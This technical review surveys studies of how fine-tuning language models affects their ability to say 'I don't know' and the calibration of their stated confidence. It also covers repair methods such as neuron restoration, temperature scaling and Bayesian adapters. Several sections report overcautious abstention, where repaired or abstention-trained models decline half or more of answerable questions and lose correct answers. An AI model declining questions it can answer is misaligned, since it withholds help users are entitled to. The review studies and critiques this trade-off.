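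These results come from training on lists of isolated facts, which few people use as their whole training set. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers, and tested the model on 229 questions about facts it knew well. After five passes through the data, accuracy was below the highest level reached in any run by 7.4 points with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test is small, so these losses amount to 17, 4 and 2 questions. Self-distillation did not make the model worse at following instructions, but attention-only training lost some of the improvement in that skill.

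The standard run reached the highest accuracy in that comparison. It rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five. A user who stopped after three would have had a more accurate model than the one they downloaded, without using any special method.

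## Does a fine-tuned model still recognise what it does not know?

A fine-tuned model probably still recognises questions that nobody could answer. Even after fine-tuning has stopped it from saying "I don't know", it carries an internal signal that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and a little further training makes it decline again. There is less evidence about ordinary questions whose answers the model lacks. If a model still recognises what it does not know, a small correction may be enough to repair it. Otherwise, it must learn its limits again.

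### Sixty updates

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They used LoRA in one version and full fine-tuning in another. Every HotpotQA question has an answer, so the training examples never show the model declining to answer. They tested the model on FalseQA, which mixes sensible questions with ones that rest on a false premise, such as "Why do horses lay their eggs in spring?" (an invented example). The model's honesty fell substantially during training.

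A chart of the training run shows the decline, but its size is hard to tell because the paper's main table starts from the damaged model and omits the untuned one. *TruthRL* (2025) compares tuned and untuned versions of the same Llama model on a different set of questions. In that comparison, when supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rewarded only accuracy, they almost completely suppressed the abstention that the untuned model had shown when prompted.

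Shi and colleagues then trained their damaged model on examples that included "I don't know" answers. Its honesty score rebounded sharply after only 60 weight updates, or under two thousand examples if each update used 32. They argue that the model must have retained the limits of its knowledge, because it could hardly have relearned them so quickly.

### Probing the hidden states

To look for more direct evidence, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state, the vector of numbers a layer produces while processing a question, and predicts some property of that question. Theirs was a logistic regression:

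p(unanswerable) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state. Training adjusts only w and b, while the language model stays fixed. If the probe can sort questions it has not seen, the layer must contain information that distinguishes the two kinds.

Probes trained on the fine-tuned model had a high AUROC at every layer, but they could have picked up a pattern that fine-tuning had created or moved. To test whether the original signal had survived, Shi and colleagues also trained probes on the untuned model and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. AUROC stayed high with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the direction w that separated the questions before fine-tuning still separated them afterwards.

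This stability is notable because even a small fine-tune detectably changes hidden states. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained pairs of LoRA models on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could identify which model in a pair had produced a hidden state with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, starting at the first layer, in all five architectures tested.

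Zolfaghari ran that test as a control for a different experiment. For each architecture, one LoRA model learned correct answers and another learned plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two models' hidden states almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 for the same procedure on the untuned models. Zolfaghari does not claim this shows that a model trained to give wrong answers still knows the right ones, and further tests give reasons to doubt it. Changes caused by any LoRA training may contribute to the separation, although Zolfaghari found them largely distinct from the difference between the correct and incorrect models. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing, so the probes had learned something tied to the wording. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations during generation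 had no reliable effect on its answers, and at the strengths tried it often produced gibberish.

Shi and colleagues' probes compare questions within one model, so the mark LoRA leaves cannot explain their result, but the rewording problem could still apply.

### Missing knowledge or odd questions?

A probe trained on FalseQA might only be detecting strange questions. "Horses" and "lay eggs" rarely appear together, and a language model's hidden states would reflect that whether or not they also encoded the limits of the model's knowledge.

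Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this kind of objection on six open-weight models without fine-tuning them. They used SelfAware and KUQ, two other sets on which Shi and colleagues measured honesty, but not FalseQA. A simple classifier given only the words in each question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94 on both sets. The makers of the sets took the answerable questions from one kind of source and wrote the unanswerable ones separately, so the two groups differ in style.

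Vocabulary did not fully explain the probes' performance, however. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that the words could predict, probes on SelfAware still reached 0.81 to 0.92. In one set of maths problems, each unanswerable problem is a lightly edited copy of an answerable one, and the word classifier was useless. Probes still transferred between that set and another collection of unanswerable maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97.

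It is less clear that a model has a single, general signal for "I cannot answer this". Probes trained on SelfAware, which has questions like "Did we invent math or discover it?", performed at or near chance on the edited maths problems. They failed less badly in some models under further controls, and Kamiński and colleagues leave the question unresolved. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also found uneven transfer. Directions learned from passages that lacked the answer gave F1 scores of 71 to 79% on SelfAware but only 59 to 62% on false-premise questions from online forums. Fine-tuning could therefore leave the signal for false premises intact while damaging another.

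These tests are also an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. Nobody can answer a question like "Why do horses lay eggs?", so recognising that it is faulty reveals little about what a particular model knows. Asking who won a village chess tournament in 1897 is a better test, because the question is sensible and somebody once knew the answer. Even then, a probe might only be detecting that the question is obscure.

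One way to check is to test whether *another* model's hidden states predict the first model's failures equally well. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) ran this test on three vision-language models. A probe's predictions reflected more than the general difficulty of the task in only one case, where their correlation with the model's accuracy was 0.44. Probes on the other two models' hidden states reached 0.35 and 0.33, and the difference from 0.44 was within the margin of error. Running the same check on a fine-tuned text model, with ordinary questions sorted by whether the base model could answer them, would be a much stronger test of Shi and colleagues' conclusion than FalseQA.

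### What "I don't know" training changes

The usual repair comes from R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The user asks the model the training questions and checks its answers. The user then keeps the training answers for the questions the model gets right, gives the others an expression of uncertainty, and trains the model on the result. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several later methods that divide the questions in the same way, and warns that they can make a model decline to answer too often or too rarely.

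Shi and colleagues compared four ways of using such data. Ordinary SFT trains the damaged model on it. Rehearsal mixes a small amount of it into the original task training. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers after one pass of SFT, which ORPO does not need. Their own method, described below, restores selected weights.

Their F1 scores and gaps allow a rough reconstruction of what each model did on FalseQA. Let r be the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and f the share of answerable ones. If the test has equal numbers of each,

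F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f) and gap = r − f

Solving the two equations gives the last two columns of this table.

| Model on FalseQA | F1 (%) | Gap (points) | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA, no repair | 56.5 | 23.3 | 50% | 26% |
| "I don't know" SFT | 68.6 | 20.9 | 86% | 65% |
| Rehearsal | 67.1 | 2.3 | 99% | 97% |
| DPO | 69.1 | 25.8 | 83% | 57% |
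| ORPO | 65.8 | 23.7 | 74% | 50% |
| Neuron restoration | 68.3 | 17.6 | 89% | 71% |

The rehearsal model declined practically everything, and the other repaired models declined at least half of the perfectly good questions.

On this test, the repairs seem mainly to have lowered the model's threshold for declining, and hardly improved its ability to decline the right questions. Suppose the model declines a question when its doubt exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it decline more questions of both kinds. If the levels of doubt follow a bell curve for each kind, the two decline rates determine how far apart the curves are, and so how well the model separates the two kinds. The distance is 0.62 standard deviations before any repair, 0.63 after ORPO, 0.66 after neuron restoration, 0.70 after SFT and 0.77 after DPO.

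That fits the idea that fine-tuning damages expression, since even the unrepaired model still responded differently to the two kinds of question. It also weakens the argument from the 60 updates, because a model can raise its F1 score quickly by learning to decline more often. A distance of 0.6 to 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.7, which is well below a high score for a probe. Either the repaired models still leave much of the signal unused, or the probes detect something odd about the questions that doesn't lead the models to decline.

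A poorly set decision threshold can hide much of a model's ability. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model said "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's own output probabilities for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. Changing only the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The model had this bias before its maker's chat training, and Villuri and colleagues leave open how fine-tuning affects it. Their result suggests that anyone who suspects a fine-tune has suppressed abstention could compare the probability of an "I don't know" answer on answerable and unanswerable questions. It may still be higher for the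 unanswerable ones, even if the model never gives that answer.

### The cost of declining too often

Users lose correct answers when a model trained to abstain declines questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of question answering with retrieved documents, includes two models from the Trust-Align project, with three and seven billion parameters, that were trained to abstain. The training raised the share of unanswerable questions the smaller model declined from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Before the training, it had correctly answered 43.2% of the questions it later wrongly declined. The larger model showed the same pattern.

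Trained abstention may also generalise poorly to new kinds of question. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions paired with a passage that might not contain the answer. Luo first used a fixed direction in the model's hidden states, before any fine-tuning, to decide when it should abstain. The accuracy of those decisions fell by less than 3 percentage points on a new dataset. When Luo trained the same judgement into LoRA weights, accuracy fell by 22 points on new data, and the result was worse than asking the model whether the passage was sufficient.

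Rehearsal's poor results may depend on the training method. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tried a similar idea, mixing 10% unanswerable maths problems into reinforcement learning. On a separate maths test, the share of unanswerable problems that Qwen2.5-7B declined rose from 1% to 81%. Most changes in accuracy on answerable problems were between 1 and 5 points, so the model could not have been declining every maths problem. On a set of factual questions, the share of unanswerable ones it declined rose from 1% to 94%, but without the rate for answerable ones, one can't tell whether it had become better at telling the two apart.

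Some of the abstention that a user's fine-tuning removes may have been unwarranted. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning by the models' makers raised abstention in smaller Gemma models even as their accuracy improved. In one of its tests, models abstained on 34.5% of answerable items. A drop in "I don't know" answers therefore shows lost honesty only if it is larger on questions the model can't answer than on those it can.

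### Restoring selected neurons

If fine-tuning leaves the signal intact, it might be possible to undo only the changes that keep the model from expressing it. Shi and colleagues try to do this with a method they call Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in the layer's output.

The method first scores each neuron on 128 honesty examples and, separately, on 128 task examples. The score s is the average squared gradient of the loss, so a high score means that small changes to the neuron would affect the loss strongly. Each neuron then gets a priority:

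priority = s(honesty) × log( s(honesty) / s(task) )

A neuron with an honesty score of 4 and a task score of 1 has a priority of 5.5. If its task score is also 4, the priority is 0, because restoring it would probably harm task performance. The method takes the top half of the neurons in each matrix as candidates. It then measures how far fine-tuning moved these candidates, relative to their original size, and keeps only those in the 40% of layers where they moved most, which leaves a fifth of the weights (0.5 × 0.4).

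These neurons go back to their values before fine-tuning. For a LoRA model, this amounts to setting the matching rows of B to zero. But they now work alongside neurons that fine-tuning has changed, and the mismatch undoes part of the benefit. The last step therefore adds a correction to the restored neurons. For each weight k that stays fine-tuned, the correction is

c = (fine-tuned value − original value) / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ × (column k of H⁻¹)

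The matrix H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the difference between the repaired and original layers' outputs on the honesty examples. Its inverse is used to calculate how to adjust some weights to offset a change in another. Shi and colleagues adapted the formula from research on pruning, which deletes weights and adjusts the rest to keep the output as close as possible to the original.

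The next table gives averages over five honesty tests for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. Times are for an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A800, a data-centre card. Rehearsal has no separate running time because it happens during the original training.

| Repair | F1 (%) | Gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Extra examples | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65 | – | – |
| "I don't know" SFT | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.05 | 5,000 | 8.8 |
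| Rehearsal | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.15 | – | – |
| DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.00 | 5,000 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.60 | 9,000 | 31.0 |
| Neuron restoration | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30 | 256 | 3.9 |

Neuron restoration had the best average on both honesty measures, lowered the task score by only 0.35 points, and needed the least data and time. ORPO came closest to it on the gap. The differences were clearer in a second model, fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Its average gap was 34.6 points without repair. "I don't know" SFT reduced the gap to 23.7 and DPO to 29.6, so both made the model worse at distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't. ORPO raised the gap to 44.0 and neuron restoration to 46.2.

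Prompting did even worse. When Shi and colleagues put a few examples of suitable uncertainty in the HotpotQA model's prompt, the average gap fell to 14.3 points. They blame instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, for weakening its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. A plain request may work better than examples. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, which also used instruction-tuned models, a one-line instruction to abstain beat a gate based on probes.

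Neuron restoration does not help on every dataset. On FalseQA, the set that motivated the method, both fine-tuned models had a smaller gap after restoration than with no repair. It is also unclear whether the chosen neurons are special. When Shi and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen neurons and kept the correction step, the HotpotQA model's average gap was 36.3 points, nearly halfway from the unrepaired model's gap to the full method's. F1 rose by almost two thirds as much as with the full method. Moving any fifth of the weights back towards the original model seems to help, though choosing them carefully helps more.

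According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty. Checking this would require the untuned model's scores. Average F1 rose by 40% over the damaged model's score for the HotpotQA model and by 28% for the medical one, so the 33.25% may measure improvement over the damaged model rather than the share of the loss recovered.

### Training stated confidence to match the internal signal

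A model could report how sure it is, rather than only answering or declining. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) uses a probe to teach models to do this. The researchers tested eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%, whether or not their answers were right. Yet in seven of the eight, a probe on the hidden states could separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88.

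Probe-targeted confidence-calibrated supervised fine-tuning uses the probe to assign a confidence to each of the model's answers, then trains the model with LoRA to state that number. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then distinguished right answers from wrong ones 91 to 115% as well as the probe did. At 70 billion parameters, closing 66% of the gap with the probe required a second stage of training and reading the probabilities behind the stated figure. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834.

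In one respect, this is better evidence of self-knowledge than FalseQA. The probe was trained on right and wrong answers to ordinary trivia, so it can't have relied on odd premises, although it may still have relied on how obscure a question was. The researchers also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another at the position where it states its confidence. This changed the stated confidence but left 83% of the answers unchanged, whereas copying activity from the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. That supports the view that the model has information about what it knows but doesn't express it. But the experiment used developers' own chat models, so it doesn't show whether the method would repair a model damaged by a user's fine-tuning.

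The training target doesn't have to come from a probe. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to train a model to choose between answering a question and handing it to someone else. The model's stated confidence also came closer to the uncertainty in its direct answers, though it was never trained to give confidence as a number.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with rank-16 LoRA to state its confidence. The confidence targets were based on how often the model gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Training only on questions where the most common answer was correct failed because the targets hardly varied. Training worked after the dataset also included the 893 of 2,000 questions that the model usually got wrong.

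## Does fine-tuning make a model's confidence less reliable?

Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make a model overconfident if training repeats the data many times. After a single pass, the model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better than before. These results differ partly because of the length of training and partly because some studies tested calibration while others tested ranking.

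### Why the loss rewards overconfidence

SFT reduces the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the example answer rises towards 1. If the model already answers a training question correctly, further training can't improve the answer, but raising its probability from 0.95 to 0.99 still cuts the loss from 0.051 to 0.010. A model with billions of weights soon gets nearly every example in a small dataset right. After that, training reduces the loss mainly by making the model's probabilities more extreme.

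The same change does harm on new questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of new true-or-false questions right and has the same confidence in every answer. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when that confidence is 80%, and rises to 0.64 at 95% confidence and 0.93 at 99%. Accuracy stays at 80% because the answers don't change, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 15 and then 19 percentage points. A user could see the problem in the loss on held-out questions, but not in training loss or accuracy.

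### Calibration error rises while accuracy holds

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, tracked this process pass by pass. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. After a couple of passes, loss on held-out questions began to rise, along with ECE, but accuracy hardly dropped. On CommonsenseQA, held-out loss was lowest after the third of ten passes.

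*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) had already reported the same problem in LLaMA-13B. With three worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the model was well calibrated on CommonsenseQA but often wrong. Fine-tuning made it more accurate, but also overconfident in its wrong answers. The table shows the results after twenty passes, with ECE in percentage points. Each row describes an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained adapters and usually has a lower ECE than one adapter alone.

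| Question set | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83 | 6 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85 | 7 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86 | 9 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69 | 19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60 | 28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 41 | 40 | 4.04 |

Giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 results in a loss of 1.39. The MMLU models had far higher losses, even though their accuracy was well above the 25% expected from guessing, because they sometimes gave the right answer a probability close to zero. A single question where the right answer gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total loss.

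The smallest training sets produced the largest calibration errors, but they also covered the hardest questions. A model that is almost certain of everything has an ECE close to its error rate, so its ECE tends to be higher on harder questions. The table therefore can't show how much of the calibration error came from having few examples.

### One pass, and better error detection

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning makes a model's mistakes easier to detect. It uses the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral-7B, and three sets of factual questions with short free-text answers. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test what the model remembers, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer.

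They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three kinds of rank-32 adapter: ordinary LoRA; DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately; and PiSSA, which starts from the main directions of the original weights instead of random ones. Each run made only one pass through the data. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, that meant 2,500 questions in batches of 64, or about 39 weight updates.

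Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.1 points on NQ-Open, 2.6 to 6.1 on TriviaQA and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD, where the models were already right about 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues then applied seven error detectors, scores meant to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For three of them, the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness, and the detector compares the answers. The table shows the change in AUROC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the three adapter methods, as a range across the nine combinations of model and question set.

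| Detector | What it measures | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How widely the ten answers spread over different meanings | +0.9 to +10.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | How many of the ten support the main answer | +1.9 to +14.2 |
| Degree of uncertainty | How closely the ten answers agree with one another | 0.0 to +11.7 |
| Sequence probability | The probability of the most likely answer | +1.3 to +11.2 |
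| Perplexity | The same, adjusted for length | +0.9 to +10.0 |
| Mean token entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | −3.9 to +8.7 |
| Predictive entropy | How improbable the model's answers are on average | −5.0 to +5.4 |

The first five detectors improved in nearly every case. The two based on entropy gave mixed results, although mean token entropy improved clearly on SQuAD in all three models. Hu and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, using one run per combination.

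#### More uniform answers

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model's answers more uniform. Semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each implies the other, so it separates "Canberra" from "Canberra, a planned city" because the first doesn't imply the second. A model that sometimes adds such details can therefore seem uncertain about a fact it consistently gets right. If fine-tuning trains it to give only the name, the remaining differences are more likely to reflect uncertainty about the answer itself.

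The standard deviation of answer length in the Llama model, used as a measure of variety, fell with LoRA from 5.0 to 1.8 tokens on NQ-Open, from 4.3 to 1.6 on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 2.9 on SQuAD.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the format alone could produce the improvement by putting short worked examples in the Llama model's prompt and leaving its weights unchanged. On SQuAD, the prompt reduced the variation in answer length to 2.4 tokens, and semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.767. On NQ-Open and TriviaQA, the variation didn't fall, and the three detectors that compare answers got slightly worse. They conclude that better detection goes with reduced variety, not with short answers as such, and that on questions without a passage, only changing the weights reduces variety.

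The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. On NQ-Open, the prompt barely shortened the answers, from an average of 11.9 tokens to 10.9, whereas LoRA shortened them to 5.3. Because the prompt never reproduced the fine-tuned format, the experiment can't show that the format would have been insufficient. The length figures also seem to combine answers to different questions, while the detectors depend on how answers to the same question vary.

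After adapter training, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, got better at separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA. They got worse on NQ-Open for every model and adapter, and results on SQuAD were mixed. In the Llama model with LoRA, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.75 to 0.72 on NQ-Open. The lack of a general improvement inside the models fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly changed how they expressed their answers.

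#### Fewer admissions of ignorance

The fine-tuned models also gave far fewer "I don't know" responses. On NQ-Open, the original Llama model declined 106 of 1,805 questions, and the LoRA version declined three. For Qwen, the number fell from 98 to three. Hu and colleagues excluded declined questions from their scores, so the scores don't penalise the fine-tuned models for declining less often. The exclusion may even favour them slightly, because the detectors got no credit when the original models declined questions that were too hard for them.

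Another of Hu and colleagues' measures, the "danger ratio", is the share of wrong answers that a model gives with above-median confidence. With confidence measured by sequence probability, the original Llama model's danger ratio on NQ-Open was 34.7%, and fine-tuning lowered it by up to 5 points. But each model has its own median, so if fine-tuning raised every confidence score by the same amount, the danger ratio wouldn't change, even though the model would have become more overconfident. For similar reasons, they decline to call their results a gain in calibration.

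### How both findings can be true

The table compares the studies on the points most likely to explain their different results.

| Study | Test questions | Passes through the data | Source of confidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly same kind as training | 20 | Answer letters | Calibration (ECE) |
| Balabanov and Linander | Mostly same kind as training | 10 | Answer letters | Calibration (ECE) |
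| Yang and colleagues | Same kind and other subjects | About 2 to 31 | Answer letters or true/false | Calibration (ECE) |
| Hu and colleagues | Same kind as training | 1 | Seven detectors | Ranking (AUROC) |

The first two studies found overconfidence even on familiar questions, and it gets worse on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and found an ECE of 16 points on held-out questions of the same kind. On computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU, it was 34 to 38 points. They don't report the untuned model's ECE on those subjects, so some of the error may predate the fine-tuning.

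The number of passes probably matters more. On the first pass, the model hasn't yet trained on the examples, so a confident mistake raises the loss as much as it would on a new question. The loss then favours good calibration, as Xie and colleagues argue in explaining why they found better calibration after SFT. By the tenth pass, the model has already learned the examples and makes few mistakes on them, so the loss does little to discourage extreme confidence. Yang and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained for the same number of updates on every dataset, which came to about two passes through BoolQ, a large set of yes-or-no questions, and about 31 through the smallest dataset. ECE was 4 points on BoolQ and 31 points on the smallest dataset, although the questions also differed in difficulty.

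A model's confidence can also rank its answers as well as before while its calibration gets much worse. In the earlier ten-question example, ECE rose but AUROC didn't change. We can't tell whether this happened in the models studied, because Hu and colleagues don't report ECE and the two ensemble studies don't report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. None of these studies asked a model to state its confidence in words, and stated confidence could change in a different way.

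Fine-tuning doesn't always improve ranking, either. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters for free-text answers. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.747 to 0.689 but raised token entropy's from 0.581 to 0.625. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy barely changed. A user therefore can't assume that a detector that worked on the original model will work as well on the fine-tuned one.

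### Correcting confidence after training

To decide when to stop fine-tuning, a user can hold back some examples, check the loss on them after each pass through the training data, and keep the version with the lowest loss. This requires no extra training. Accuracy is a poor guide because it can hold steady long after calibration starts to get worse.

**Temperature scaling** corrects the probabilities of a finished model. The model computes a raw score z for every option, and the user divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

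p(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two options' scores differ by 3, the model's confidence in the higher one is 0.95. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.82. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The user tries different temperatures on held-out questions with known answers and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss.

**Ensembles** average the predictions of several adapters trained with different random starting points and data orders. Repeated passes over the training data often make each adapter confident about a different wrong answer. If one adapter gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 and another gives Melbourne 0.98, neither city gets more than about 0.5 in the average. The adapters can share one copy of the base model, so they need little extra storage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 13-billion-parameter model took up 25 gigabytes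 and each adapter 30 megabytes. However, training five adapters takes five times as long as training one.

The improvement from ensembling is modest. In Yang and colleagues' tests on six question sets, ensembles of three reduced average ECE from 19.8 points to 15.2. Balabanov and Linander found that an ensemble of five helped on CommonsenseQA but made no significant difference on the two small MMLU sets. They suggest that the adapters had overfitted before learning anything that carried over to new questions.

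**Laplace-LoRA**, Yang and colleagues' own method, starts from the fact that many slightly different adapters would fit a small dataset about equally well. After ordinary training has produced the adapter weights θ*, the method puts a bell-shaped distribution around them:

P(θ | data) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), where Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Here F measures how quickly the model's predictions on the training data change as the weights move away from θ*, and λ is the strength of the prior preference for small weights. If the data hardly constrain some weights, Σ is large in those directions. The method then averages the answer probabilities over the whole distribution of weights. If two options again have scores 3 apart, and uncertainty about the weights gives this difference a standard deviation of 3, the averaged confidence is about 0.80 instead of 0.95.

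Calculating Σ in full for six million adapter weights would be impossible, so Yang and colleagues use a compressed approximation for each matrix. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model with this method took 8.4 to 10.9 gigabytes of memory, at most 5% more than LoRA alone. That fits on a consumer graphics card, and the code for the method is public.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into training. It learns a distribution over adapters instead of a single adapter. The training objective rewards fitting the data and penalises distributions that differ too much from a broad starting assumption. To answer a question, the method draws several adapters and averages their predictions. If the distribution shrinks to a single point, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. Training takes about 23% longer and uses almost no extra memory.

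The next table compares these methods on Llama 2 7B, with ECE in points. The average covers six sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

| Method | ECE, small WinoGrande set | ECE, BoolQ | Average ECE, six sets | Answering time (plain LoRA = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 30.8 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 1 |
| Dropout while answering | 29.5 | 7.5 | 17.3 | About 4 |
| Ensemble of saved checkpoints | 25.2 | 3.2 | 15.2 | About 3 |
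| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 | About 1 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 | About 4.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 4.9 | 2.1 | 5.0 | About 2.8 |

Bayesian-LoRA's headline 84% reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from the small WinoGrande dataset, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Across all six datasets, it does no better than Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling, which takes a few lines of code, achieves most of the same improvement.

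The comparison may also be unfairly favorable to Bayesian-LoRA. The ECE figures for the other methods match those in Yang and colleagues' paper to the last decimal, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. Lin and colleagues trained their model with label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence by itself, and the earlier experiments apparently didn't use it.

All of these corrections work less well when the test questions come from a different dataset than the training questions. For models trained on OpenBookQA, the average ECE on the four MMLU subjects was about 18 points with temperature scaling, 17 with Laplace-LoRA and 15 with Bayesian-LoRA, compared with about 36 with plain LoRA.

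### Changing the training itself

**Label smoothing** gives the model a less extreme target. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the right answer's target is 0.925 instead of 1, and each wrong answer's is 0.025. Raising the right answer's probability above 0.925 increases the loss, so training no longer pushes it toward 1. Hugging Face's training software has a setting for label smoothing, which makes it one of the easiest remedies to try.

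Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restrain fine-tuning: a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of the original, and very strong weight decay, which shrinks the adapter's B matrix at every update. They set the weight decay to between 100 and 1,000, compared with the usual 0.01. Weight decay this strong prevented the extreme held-out losses on the MMLU sets, which ensembling alone did not, but it usually lowered accuracy.

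**Dropout** switches off random parts of the adapter during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. Ordinary dropout, applied to the adapter's input, hardly helped in the comparison above, even when it stayed on while the model answered. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a more aggressive version, which removes random columns of A and rows of B. If each has a 50% chance of removal, each entry in the product BA has a 75% chance of being zero. The method also averages several random versions when the model answers, and the paper reports better accuracy and calibration than with standard LoRA.

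**Uncertainty-aware losses** penalise confident mistakes directly. For each token in the example answer, Krishnan and colleagues check whether the model's first choice matches it. Their loss is

Loss = − average over wrong tokens of [ p · log tanh(H) ] − average over right tokens of [ (1 − p) · log(1 − tanh(H)) ]

Here p is the probability of the model's first choice, and H is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability widely across tokens. The function tanh maps H to the range from 0 to 1. When the first choice is wrong, the penalty is 1.04 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, but 0.09 if the model gave it 0.4 and two alternatives 0.3 each.

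With this loss, semantic entropy's AUROC on CoQA reached 0.774 for Llama 2 7B, above both the ordinary fine-tune (0.689) and the original model (0.747). Krishnan and colleagues measured how well uncertainty tracks answer quality, but didn't report an ECE that could be compared with the other remedies'. The loss also scores each token separately, so it counts a correct answer in different words as a mistake. The loss works with LoRA, but a hobbyist would have to replace the standard loss function in the training script.

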